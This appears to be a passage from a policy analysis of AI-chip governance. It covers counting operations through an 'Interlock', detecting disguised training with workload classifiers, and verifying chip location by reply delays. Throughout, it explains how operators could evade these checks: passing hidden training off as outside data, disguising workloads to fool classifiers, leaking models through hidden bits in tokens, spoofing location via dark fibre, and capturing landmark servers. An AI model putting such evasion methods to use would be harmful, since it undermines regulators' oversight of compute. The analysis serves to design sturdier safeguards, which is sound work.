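Petrie and Aarne instead propose an "Interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the chip. Because the Interlock handles the data itself, it does not have to rely on the chip to report what it received. It can also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, so that no one can read or alter it on the way to another Interlock. The chip can remain a black box, so the design would be easier to adapt to new chips whose makers share few details.

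The drawback is speed. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory and 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, but only 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favour building the Interlock into the network card, partly because other companies could supply a replacement. But the 72 chips in an NVL72 rack can exchange data without using the network card. Although Petrie and Aarne do not say so, a network-card Interlock would therefore probably have to treat the rack as a single unit, or the switches inside the rack would need guarantee processors too.

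An Interlock can establish what entered and left a chip, but not how much work the chip did. Petrie and Aarne assume that the Interlock can accurately count its chip's operations, perhaps from performance counters, the instructions or power use. Using counters or instructions requires some of the trust in the chip that the data-path design was supposed to make unnecessary, and power use gives only an approximate count.

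Work that a developer declares in advance or as it happens can be checked more strongly. The guarantee processor would recompute randomly chosen parts of the results and compare them with the chip's answers, which could reveal that a declared operation never took place. This check would be less useful against undeclared operations, because there would be no declared result to compare. Ideally, the guarantee processor would be as fast as one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell chip.

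A complete record of declared operations would also be too large for each device to keep. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would grow by 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips. The total number of operations is much easier to summarise.

### Counting without counting twice

The distributed count works as follows:

1. The operator switches every chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
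2. Each Interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero.
3. The count rises as the chip works. Whenever the chip sends data, its Interlock attaches its entire log, which lists every source it knows about and the operations performed by each.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any new sources to its own log. For a source already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

For each source *i*, the update is

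log(*i*) = max(own log(*i*), received log(*i*))

and the total is the sum over all sources. The maximum is the right choice because a source's count can only rise, so the higher figure is the more recent one and already includes the lower.

In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only one running total, B would send back a total of 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own 2,000 twice. With a separate entry for each chip, B returns a log that lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A has already recorded its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

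A log with a million sources would be about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange, though it would add a lot to short, frequent messages. Large clusters could shorten the log by summarising groups of chips.

When a chip sends data as a continuous stream, it might do more work after the Interlock has sent the log. The log would therefore include an allowance for that work, and the Interlock would halt the stream if the chip exceeded the allowance.

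The count can also miss work that never leads to a message. Suppose many chips generate practice solutions for training a model, and only the chips with good solutions pass anything on. The failed attempts helped the developer find the good ones, but no other chip receives a log that includes them. Petrie and Aarne mention this exception in a footnote, but it could matter a great deal for developers who train models on selected examples of machine-written reasoning.

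### Hidden work in outside data

Training data, software and users' questions come from outside the cluster. A developer could therefore do part of a training run elsewhere, bring in the result as "external data" and restart the count from zero. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, acknowledge that a developer could pass off hidden work as training data and call the problem "likely solvable".

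Petrie and Aarne suggest two solutions. In both, the Interlock first records the amount of incoming data and its fingerprint. Under the first, an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by tracing the sources of random samples, and signs a statement that people produced it. Under the second, the data has to wait a certain time, and either somebody confirms having seen the fingerprint that long ago or the fingerprint appears in the history of a public blockchain. Small amounts could enter without either check, but the Interlock would keep a running total.

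As with enclosures, if 1 per cent of the dataset were machine-made, 300 random samples would have a 95 per cent chance of including some of it. But the auditor also has to recognise it, and text from a good language model can be very hard to tell from a person's. A developer may also have honest reasons to use machine-made data, in which case the log should include the work of producing it.

A delay avoids these judgements but causes problems for work that depends on fresh data. It also proves only that the data is old, so it makes hidden work slower to use without revealing where the data came from.

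### Ten runs and nine waits

Petrie and Aarne illustrate the delay with chips that halt when a workload reaches 10^26 operations and that load outside data only once it is three months old. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 operations could save the partly trained model as a checkpoint, wait three months and load it as the start of a "new" run. They write that reaching 10^27 this way would require ten restarts and take at least 30 months.

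Ten runs have only nine waits between them, however. If each wait lasts *d* and each run lasts *t*, the total time for *n* runs is

*T* = (*n* − 1) × *d* + *n* × *t*

The nine waits add up to 27 months. Including the runs, the total would be just over 30 months if each run took ten days, and 47 months if each took two months. The original training data might also have to wait three months, but the developer could register the data's fingerprint well before the project began.

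This calculation assumes that the runs happen one after another. A developer with enough chips could instead train ten models at the same time, each with 10^26 operations, wait three months once, and then combine the models or use their outputs to train another. About 10^27 operations would then have contributed to the result. This route is an inference from the rules in the example, and it would probably produce a worse model than one continuous run with the same number of operations.

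Petrie and colleagues discuss a similar problem with models that leave flexHEG hardware. They think combining such models or training them further is unlikely to improve them more than a tenfold increase in computation would, and they suggest setting limits conservatively. That gain could make a 10^26 run equivalent to a 10^27 run, so a regulator who wanted to prevent this might need a limit well below 10^26.

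Delays are more effective against clusters that try to train one model together, because those clusters have to exchange updates constantly. Petrie and Aarne think that delays of even a few seconds could slow the training considerably.

### Undeclared links and badly written rules

An undeclared connection could avoid the delay. O'Gara and colleagues describe how two supposedly separate clusters could each process part of the training data and exchange only their averaged updates. A few compromised devices could connect the clusters. In the cost formula, *N* would fall from thousands of chips to a handful, so an expensive physical attack might become affordable. The log would offer little protection if the compromised devices removed the other cluster's entries before passing on its data.

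FlexHEG could require chips to declare their connections and obtain approval before they exchange encryption keys. This would stop an uncompromised device from joining an unapproved cluster, but a compromised device that already has the keys could still pass data to an outsider.

Developers can sometimes evade a rule without tampering with the hardware. A limit on the size of a single model does little to restrict a system made of several models, each trained separately to handle different questions. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip could not easily detect that it was training only one part of a larger system. They suggest that regulators review basic information about training runs and look for large numbers of similar ones. They also expect developers to gain less from this tactic because dividing a system into smaller parts would make it less capable.

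Other rules depend on a classifier, a program that infers the type of work from measurements. An open adversary can keep changing a forbidden workload until the classifier accepts it. A covert adversary must be more careful, because a regulator could later improve the classifier and rerun it on old logs. Petrie and Aarne note that a classifier would be hard to keep secret from a state, and that some agreements would require the parties to publish it.

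A developer whose workload triggers a false alarm may be unable to show that the workload was innocent without revealing trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could construct a small, harmless example that triggers the same mistake.

### Tests of workload classifiers

Two experiments from 2026 measured how well classifiers detect training when someone tries to disguise it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and alternated between inventing disguises and improving the classifier for five rounds.

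The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy overall, but it wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the other work as training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would produce about 300 false alarms each time a regulator checked them all. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training.

In the last round, the evader had a copy of the previous classifier, as if a developer had stolen it from the regulator. Detection fell to 6 per cent for the most successful disguise. After retraining on other attacks of this kind, the classifier detected between 43 and 87 per cent of new ones. It detected at least 99.6 per cent of training spread over several GPUs, even when the disguise was new. The multi-GPU result is encouraging because frontier training needs many chips.

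The extra energy that training requires also helps the regulator. Training takes about three times as much computation as running a finished model on the same amount of text, so a developer can spread out the extra energy use but not eliminate it.

All these results depend on genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware prevents the operator from altering the counters or sending false data to the monitor. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead used an external probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. This experiment is closer than Rahman and Tajdari's to flexHEG, which had a prototype based on detailed power measurements by April 2025.

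Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, use of a finished AI model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tried four ways to disguise training as ordinary use. An improved classifier, trained without examples of the disguise being tested, detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. For the fourth, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its average detection rate ran from 48 to 88 per cent. They added a rule designed for that disguise, which raised the rate to at least 98 per cent, but this result is weaker evidence of how well the rule would work against a disguise nobody has tried yet.

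The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so an evader would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time. A company might find this too expensive, but a state with spare chips might accept it. The probe also requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. An experiment on one GPU cannot show how well it would work across a data centre.

Both experiments identified the type of work, which is easier than counting operations. In April 2026, Ansari still listed on-chip operation counters and flexHEG among the mechanisms that need research and development.

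### Who vouches for the count

Even a perfect counter would depend on people outside the data centre. The next table shows how closely each of them is examined in Petrie and Aarne's counting design and threat models, and in the two experiments.

| Outside party | Power over the result | Honest mistakes | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data auditor | Decides whether incoming data contains hidden work | Sampling suggested, but no error rate | Not considered |
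| Timestamp provider | Confirms that data is old enough | Not considered | Blockchain suggested as an alternative, without analysis |
| Author of the rules | Decides what counts as a violation | Analysed | Several parties must approve updates |
| Author of the classifier | Decides which work looks like training | Tested | Backdoor named but not tested |

A corrupt data auditor could probably do the most damage. By signing for a checkpoint's fingerprint, the auditor could let in the results of 10^26 operations that the log would count as zero, even with the enclosure intact and every Interlock working correctly. As one remedy, which Petrie and Aarne do not propose, auditors from different countries could sample the same data independently. The developer could also be required to keep the data so that someone else could check it years later.

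A corrupt timestamp provider could certify that a new checkpoint was three months old. In the example with ten runs, this would remove all 27 months of waiting. Backdating an entry in a public blockchain would be much harder, because many people keep copies. But a guarantee processor in an isolated data centre would need somebody to supply the blockchain's history, and that supplier could become the new trusted party.

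Rahman and Tajdari mention a worst case for classifiers in which a developer infiltrates the regulator and replaces the classifier with a backdoored one. They want the monitoring software to attest to its own identity, which would reveal a replacement made at the data centre. If the version the regulator approved already contained the backdoor, the attestation would match the reference values and would not reveal it.

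*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do without an outside timestamp provider. A device at the edge of the data centre would compute fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves. Optical splitters would give the operator and the inspector their own copies, and both could record the time. Neither could backdate a fingerprint without contradicting the other's record. An inspector could later demand the original data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it.

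The design assumes that guards have ruled out every other connection, and the device would still miss some of what passes through it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token, or fragment of text, could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information even if inspectors could rerun the data centre's AI models to check their answers. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The recipient could then decode the model and present it to another data centre as training data, where an auditor would have to recognise it. Cankaya and colleagues leave hidden information in incoming data to future research, and they have not yet built the device or had security specialists attack it.

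## Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

Export controls depend on the country where a chip is used, which an operation count does not show. Several proposals would therefore have chips prove roughly where they are. In the leading method, a landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number to sign and measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server.

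### Why not GPS or an internet address

According to the 2024 IAPS report, GPS can place a device within 3 to 100 metres, while timing its replies places it within 10 to 1,000 kilometres. IAPS rejected GPS as the main method because civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to imitate. One research team imitated them for about $200, and another used false signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. A chip that relied on a GPS receiver would report a false position if it received false signals. Satellite signals also have trouble reaching the inside of a data centre.

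An IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, is no better as evidence of location. The owner can send traffic through a computer in another country so that the address points there. Address databases are imprecise even when nobody is disguising a location. Gill, Ganjali and colleagues, in *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010), note that the databases often give the headquarters of the organisation that registered the address.

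A later implementation memo, which builds on the IAPS report, returns to satellite positioning for data centres near borders. It suggests using authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo system, which would require owners to install antennas. Authentication makes signals much harder to fake, but an owner who controls the antenna might still put it in one country and the chip in another.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

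Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. If a signal takes *T* milliseconds to travel one way, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

*D* = 200 × *T* in fibre, or *D* = 300 × *T* in a vacuum

The server measures only the round trip, so it uses half of that time as *T*. This is safe even if the signal was faster in one direction, because each direction covers at least the distance between server and chip. Each millisecond of round-trip time, including the time the chip takes to compute its signature, therefore adds 100 kilometres to the fibre bound and 150 to the vacuum bound.

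The delay gives only a maximum distance, and the real distance is often far smaller because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. In one IAPS example, a packet from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres, though the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. IAPS also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. With a delay that long, the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

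IAPS illustrates the fibre bound with a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip, with the nearest landmark server in Osaka. If the company installs the chip in Tokyo, the one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka and cannot be in China. If the company resells it to a buyer in Shanghai, the time is 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres from Osaka. That range includes most of China as well as all of Japan, so the regulator would have reason to investigate.

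The Tokyo chip passes by less than 30 kilometres, as the nearest corner of China is about 960 kilometres from Osaka, measured on a map. With the vacuum bound, the same reply gives a limit of 1,400 kilometres. The regulator could then no longer rule out Shanghai, which is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, even though the chip is where it should be.

### Finding a chip

A regulator might want to know where a chip is, or only whether it is outside a forbidden country. IAPS treats these as separate problems because an owner who manipulates delays can interfere much more with locating the chip than with checking that it is outside the country.

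The delay of a chip's replies to a landmark server determines the size of a circle around that server, and the chip should be where the circles from several servers overlap. O'Gara and colleagues also describe methods that compare the delays with past measurements and choose the most likely region. Many systems then report a single point, such as the centre of the overlap.

The owner can add delay by holding back replies or sending them on a detour. This enlarges every circle and makes the location less precise. AI Frontiers points out that the possible area might grow to cover the whole globe, which would itself suggest tampering. Small delays are harder to tell from ordinary congestion. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Kaliningrad, Russia, whose owner could fairly easily enlarge the area to include Gdansk, Poland, about 100 kilometres away.

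With selective delay, the owner slows the replies to some servers more than others, which moves the centre of the overlap. An owner in South Africa who wanted a chip to appear to be in Canada would need this method, because a uniform delay long enough to make Canada a possible location would make almost everywhere else possible too. The owner would have to know where the servers are and keep the false delays consistent.

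IAPS cites Gill and colleagues for the claim that added delay can shift a chip's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. The original experiment supports a narrower claim. Gill and colleagues used 50 computers on a research network. Each took a turn as the attacker, trying to appear in 50 false locations, while the other 49 served as landmarks. An attack counted as detected if the area where the landmarks' distance estimates overlapped exceeded a million square kilometres, about the area of Texas and California combined.

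The 74 per cent figure applies to attempted moves of less than 1,000 kilometres within North America. Only 36 per cent of all attempted moves there escaped detection. The median error grew by about 700 metres for every kilometre of attempted movement, so an attacker aiming 1,000 kilometres away would typically miss by about 700 kilometres. Attackers who knew how the servers converted delay into distance came closer to their targets but had to add more delay, and the size limit caught 83 per cent of them. That limit, a million square kilometres, is more than three times the area of Poland, so a regulator working near a border would need a stricter one, which should catch more attacks but also reject more legitimate machines.

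*Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2017) showed, contrary to the earlier view, that a cheating machine can choose the country in which it appears, in some cases to within 100 kilometres of the intended spot. The attacks targeted common timing methods that do not protect the measurements from alteration, so the result does not fully apply to a chip that signs a fresh random number.

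An owner can also reduce delay by leasing dark fibre, which is unused optical cable. A private line avoids the queues and detours of the public internet. The shorter delay shrinks the circles around the servers, which would make the regulator more confident in the chip's estimated location. If most of the servers lie on one side of the chip, that estimate may shift towards them and be wrong.

### Ruling out a forbidden country

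To rule out a country, the regulator needs only one server that is close enough to the chip and far enough from the border. Let *B* be the distance in kilometres from the server to the nearest point of the forbidden country, and *R* the round-trip time in milliseconds. Under the fibre bound, the chip is outside that country if

100 × *R* < *B*

and under the vacuum bound if 150 × *R* < *B*. The distance *B* has to start at the server, because that is the centre of the circle.

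A smuggler cannot pass this test by adding delay. A chip in Shanghai is 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so if its reply travels through fibre, the fibre bound is at least 1,360 kilometres, and slowing the reply only increases it. Delaying only some replies also fails, because every circle still contains the chip. The overlap therefore contains the chip too, and cannot lie entirely outside the country where the chip is. Gill and colleagues moved the centre of the overlap, but the chip's true location remained inside it.

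This protection works only if an inconclusive result counts as a failure. The owner of a chip in Kaliningrad that replies slowly could argue that it might be in Poland or Lithuania, and a regulator who needed proof of smuggling would have to accept that. IAPS proposes a fixed time limit, after which the chip counts as not cleared. A chip that doesn't reply at all would also have to count as not cleared, or its owner could avoid the test by disconnecting it. But chips in transit or in a warehouse have legitimate reasons for not replying. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that a smuggler could therefore divert chips between export and installation without this check detecting it.

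Dark fibre would not let a smuggler beat the bound of 200 kilometres per millisecond, because signals travel no faster in it than in other fibre. A radio, laser or satellite link might approach 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would make a chip look up to a third nearer than it is. A chip in Shanghai could then seem to be 907 kilometres from Osaka and pass a check that uses the fibre bound. IAPS thinks this would take much more effort than leasing fibre and might not work, because changing from fibre to radio and back also takes time.

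The vacuum bound removes even that possibility, but IAPS expects it to reject honest chips quite often, perhaps more than half the time. This is a rough impression from some experiments with real ping times, not a measured rate. The next table shows how quickly a chip must reply, calculated from the two bounds.

| Distance from server to forbidden country | Longest round trip, fibre bound | Longest round trip, vacuum bound |
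|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 0.5 ms | 0.33 ms |
| 100 km (IAPS's figure for Gdansk to Kaliningrad) | 1 ms | 0.67 ms |
| 960 km (Osaka to China) | 9.6 ms | 6.4 ms |
| 3,000 km | 30 ms | 20 ms |

The Tokyo chip's round trip of 9.33 milliseconds to the Osaka server is within the fibre limit but exceeds the vacuum limit. A server in Tokyo would solve the problem. It would be about 1,080 kilometres from China, so the vacuum limit would be 7.2 milliseconds, which should be plenty for a reply from the same city. Adding servers could prevent many rejections of honest chips. Extra servers help less near a border, where the time limit is shorter, because even a chip in the same city as the server may need more than a millisecond to compute and return its signature.

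The whole argument can be stated as a derivation with five conditions. A quick reply proves that the chip is outside the forbidden country if:

- only the registered chip can sign with its identity key;
- the server is where the regulator believes it is, and reports its timings honestly;
- nobody could predict the random number and have the chip sign it early;
- no link carried the signal faster than the speed in the bound;
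- the server is farther from the forbidden country than the calculated maximum distance.

The vacuum bound guarantees only the condition about speed. A fresh random number prevents the reply from being signed early, and whether the server is far enough from the border depends on geography. The remaining conditions hold only if keys stay secret and servers report delays truthfully. An extracted key would let a computer in Osaka answer for a chip in Shanghai, and a server under the smuggler's control could report a falsely short delay. Petrie and colleagues write that a location check needs only a chip that can reliably prove its identity, not a full flexHEG device, but that better physical protection for the key would make the check much more trustworthy.

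Another suggestion is to let the chip measure the delay itself, perhaps without telling the server which chip it is. The chip could then sign a statement that it is in a permitted area without revealing its approximate location. The regulator would have to rely on the chip's clock and firmware, which are in the owner's possession, instead of the server's clock.

### When servers learn what delay is normal

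The implementation memo uses a curve based on the delays of messages between its landmark servers, instead of the fixed speed of 200 kilometres per millisecond. The curve gives a maximum distance for each delay and covers about 95 per cent of the measurements. Because ordinary internet traffic moves more slowly than light in fibre, the curve gives smaller circles and should clear more chips that have not been smuggled. But the other 5 per cent of measurements come from servers that are farther apart than the curve allows, and a smuggler can try to build a connection as fast as theirs.

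Dark fibre is dangerous here because it can carry a signal faster than the curve allows. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) cites an estimate that internet traffic moves at about four-ninths of the speed of light, or 133 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose the curve allowed exactly that speed, and a smuggler had a straight fibre from Shanghai to Osaka. The signal would take 6.8 milliseconds one way, and the curve would put the chip at most 907 kilometres from Osaka. The regulator would clear a chip that the fixed fibre bound would have rejected. This invented example is the smuggler's best case, because real cables are longer than a straight line.

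IAPS's 2024 report estimates that one strand of dark fibre costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which comes to about $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdansk. It calls these figures gross estimates and adds that many likely adversaries already have access to such lines. It found no published calculation of how much a smuggler could reduce delay by using dark fibre, because most research on locating devices over the internet assumes that nobody uses it.

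The line's cost hardly depends on the number of chips because the messages are tiny, so in the cost formula the lease is part of *F* and *c* is close to zero. For 10,000 chips, even the most expensive Kaliningrad line would cost less than $12 per chip per month. Rented at $2 an hour each, those chips would earn about $14.4 million in 30 days, so the lease would cost less than 1 per cent of the income.

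### What researchers have measured

Accuracy depends heavily on where the servers are and whether the operator of the machine being located cooperates. Gill and colleagues surveyed methods with typical errors of 35 to 194 kilometres, all measured on machines whose operators were not trying to cheat. IAPS's 2024 report mentions a newer algorithm with a median error below 10 kilometres, given excellent server coverage.

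The implementation memo relies on a European test that used 80 servers and had a median error under 100 kilometres. Elsewhere, the memo describes this as accuracy within a 100-kilometre radius, which overstates the result because up to half of the errors could have been much larger. A test in the United States reached similar precision with 450 servers.

Abdou and colleagues' 2015 method checks a location the owner has claimed. It uses three servers that form a triangle around the claimed place and treats delays as distances. The three smaller triangles between the machine and each pair of servers have the same total area as the large triangle if the machine is inside it, and a larger total area if the machine is outside. Extra delay usually increases the total further, so adding it tends to make a false claim easier to detect.

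In tests with computers in the United States and Canada, the method rejected 97 per cent (1,749 of 1,803) of false location claims that were more than 200 kilometres from the truth. That is a good result for deterring companies with a few chips to hide. However, the smallest triangle that worked well was larger than Japan, with the same area as a circle about 400 kilometres in radius.

A more recent measurement shows that results can be much worse without dedicated servers nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) timed a cloud GPU from 30 public measurement points. The smallest circle of possible locations had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, too large to separate Japan from China. The method accepted the true location and rejected nine of 11 false ones spread around the world. One of 169 responding probes reported an impossibly short delay, apparently because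 its operator had registered the wrong location, an honest mistake that can have the same effect as a dishonest server.

Companies have begun to use the method. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype on NVIDIA's H100 and say that NVIDIA is developing its own version, which estimates location from delays in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a new NVIDIA requirement that younger cloud companies outside the United States install its Fleet Intelligence software, which combines these delays with other data from the servers. The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement. It also reports that researchers at Georgetown University's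 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best.

These deployments weaken an objection from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which in March 2026 called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA, a member of the association, told him in technical discussions that it could meet the requirements. However, feasibility for cooperative customers does not show how well the checks would work against smugglers.

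### Two levels of confidence

IAPS's 2024 report concludes that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably circumvent location checks, and says that even the best timing methods will not always locate chips held by covert or open adversaries. The later memo sounds much more confident. It says that VPNs, proxies and artificial delay "cannot defeat the verification system", and that attacks with dark fibre or satellite links would require significant resources and specialised knowledge.

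The 2024 conclusion and the memo differ partly because the former concerns finding a chip anywhere in the world, while the latter is mainly about keeping chips out of forbidden countries. For that narrower purpose, the memo is right that a proxy or added delay cannot make a distant chip pass the location check, as long as the regulator counts an inconclusive result as a failure and the chip's key stays secret.

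The memo is less convincing on reduced delay. The 2024 report says that leasing dark fibre would probably not be very difficult for covert or open adversaries, and the memo gives no new evidence that it is. Dark fibre would also help an adversary more against the memo's calibrated curve than against the fixed bound. The memo proposes looking for suspicious routes and comparing the results with information from internet providers, but those providers may see little of a private line.

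The memo proposes flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days, because network faults occasionally produce false alarms. This protects honest owners with bad connections, but it could also help smugglers, since an occasional mistake would not get their chips flagged.

In the newest IAPS assessment, published in September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald return to the earlier caution, writing that owners can evade the method by lengthening or shortening delays. They still rate its effectiveness as "High". This is consistent because they consider a mechanism useful if it makes evasion more costly, so their rating should not be read as a probability of catching a state.

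### How much an imperfect check deters

Despite its doubts about location checks, IAPS argues in its 2024 report that they are better than nothing. It compares them to a spam filter, which stops most junk mail even though skilled senders get past it. Some smugglers would miscalculate and report an impossible location. Companies that fear exposure would not try to fake one, and covert adversaries would struggle to keep their false locations plausible all the time. Even an open adversary would have to pay for and maintain the deception, and an occasional failure could expose its smuggling network.

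The argument works well for a company with a reputation and assets within the regulator's reach. It is weaker for an organised smuggler, because one private line can serve thousands of chips. If each day's check had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the deception, the smuggler would have a 97 per cent chance of being caught within a year. But the checks are not really independent, because a line that is fast enough one day will probably be fast enough the next. The risk may therefore be high in the first weeks and very low afterwards.

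Jacob Feldgoise, an author of CSET's study of location checks, told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that the checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter. CSET found that only timing and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to meet its criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, timing always detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. Feldgoise still says that timing has serious limitations, and he recommends inspections for following up suspicious results.

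The value of those leads depends on how many honest chips fail. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 chips, of which smugglers have moved 100 to a forbidden country, and all 100 fail the check. If half of the honest chips also fail, as they might under the vacuum bound, the regulator has 5,050 failures to investigate, and only about one in 50 is a smuggled chip. If 5 per cent of the honest chips fail, there are 595 failures, and about one in six is a smuggled chip. A small enforcement agency could make some use of the shorter list. If it had the longer one, smugglers could expect to wait a long time for a visit, and owners of honest chips would soon learn that most failures are false alarms.

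## Landmark servers, chip registries and who runs them

A quick reply shows that a chip is where it should be only if the landmark server is where the regulator believes it is and reports the delay accurately. Somebody has to install that server, update its software and decide what happens when a chip fails the check. A timing check therefore requires less trust in the chip's owner and more in the people who run the landmarks. Many schemes also rely on a chip registry, which records where each chip should be.

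### What a landmark network needs

In its 2024 report, IAPS estimates that at most several dozen servers could cover the world. The Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia might need one for each major city or area because they are close to restricted countries. IAPS very tentatively estimates that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 36 servers would cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years, which fits IAPS's overall estimate of less than $1 million. Investigating the chips that fail would cost extra.

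The landmark servers cost little compared with the many other things they depend on. The next table applies the four-degree scale to the 2024 report and the later implementation memo. The middle column is an inference, except where the text below names a source.

| What the network needs | What could go wrong | IAPS report (2024) | IAPS memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure servers | An attacker reports false delays | Analysed | Analysed |
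| Hosts, who own the buildings or machines | One host can tamper with many servers | Assumed honest | Assumed honest |
| An operator | It can clear or fail any chip | Left as an open question | Not named, though security companies might help |
| Software updates for the servers | One bad update changes every server | Not named | Not named |
| Clocks | A slow clock makes a chip seem nearer | Server clock assumed sound | Assumed sound |
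| Calibration data | A bad curve misleads every server | Assumed honest | Method explained, honesty assumed |
| Certificates and keys for landmarks | A thief signs false delays | Left for later design | Assumed sound |
| Internet carriers | Unusual routes distort delays | Honest detours analysed | Honest detours analysed |
| Chip registry | A false entry hides a smuggled chip | Assumed accurate | Assumed accurate |

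Both documents concentrate on outsiders who break into servers. Neither considers a host or an operator who cheats.

The clock is probably the least worrying of these assumptions. A landmark only has to measure a short interval, so its clock doesn't need to show the right date or agree with the chip's. For a chip in Shanghai to pass the fibre limit at Osaka, the server's clock would have to run about 30 per cent slow, even if the smuggler had a perfectly straight cable. Comparing the server with any other clock would reveal a constant error that large, but might miss one that somebody introduced only during the measurement.

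Software updates to landmark servers deserve more attention than they get. All the landmarks would probably run the same program, so whoever signs its updates could make every server report false delays at once. A firmware signer has the same power over chips, but flexHEG requires several signatures for an update, and the landmark designs include no equivalent.

### Taking over a landmark

IAPS points out that sending false reports from a captured landmark may be more reliable for an attacker than slowing down or speeding up real traffic, because congestion and detours don't affect false reports.

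IAPS cites an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 kilometres, more than the distance from Qingdao, in China, to Seoul. The system tested combines readings from many servers to estimate one position. If a single nearby server is enough to approve a chip, an attacker who controls that server can get the chip approved from anywhere in the world.

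Landmarks are also easier to attack when they are close to the attacker. IAPS gives the example of landmarks inside China, which would help to locate chips there more precisely. Agents of the Chinese military could probably reach these machines and attack the hardware directly, which would give them many more options than attacking over the internet. A regulator that only wants to confirm that chips are not in China can avoid this danger by using servers in permitted countries. But it still needs servers near the border, and IAPS warns that adding more of them around a sensitive area also creates more targets.

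IAPS suggests locked cages, malware protection, and servers that can run only the necessary programs. Its memo adds that landmarks could run in trusted execution environments and attest to their own software. This would help against a remote hacker but much less against a dishonest host, who has the access that Chuang and colleagues needed to forge such attestations.

The memo's procedure also gives one server special influence. The chip first connects to a landmark whose address the owner already has, and that landmark passes the chip's address to others near the claimed location. If the owner can choose the first landmark, they could pick a compromised one that passes the address only to other compromised servers. The memo doesn't discuss this possibility, but a simple remedy would be for the regulator to choose the servers at random and treat a missing measurement as a failure.

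### Two servers out of three

How much damage one compromised landmark can do depends on the rule for combining the results. Suppose that each server independently has a 2 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control. With one server per region, false clearance is possible in 2 per cent of regions. If each region has three servers and two must agree, the chance falls to

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

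or about 0.12 per cent. The following table also assumes that each server independently fails to clear an honest chip 10 per cent of the time. All these figures are invented for illustration.

| Rule for clearing a chip | False clearance possible | Honest chip not cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The only server clears it | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of three clears it | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Two of three clear it | 0.12% | 2.8% |
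| All three clear it | 0.0008% | 27% |

Adding servers can make the system less secure if passing the check with any one of them is enough. Each extra server gives honest owners another chance to pass, but it also gives smugglers another server to take over. Compared with using a single server, requiring two out of three makes honest owners more likely to pass and smugglers less likely to.

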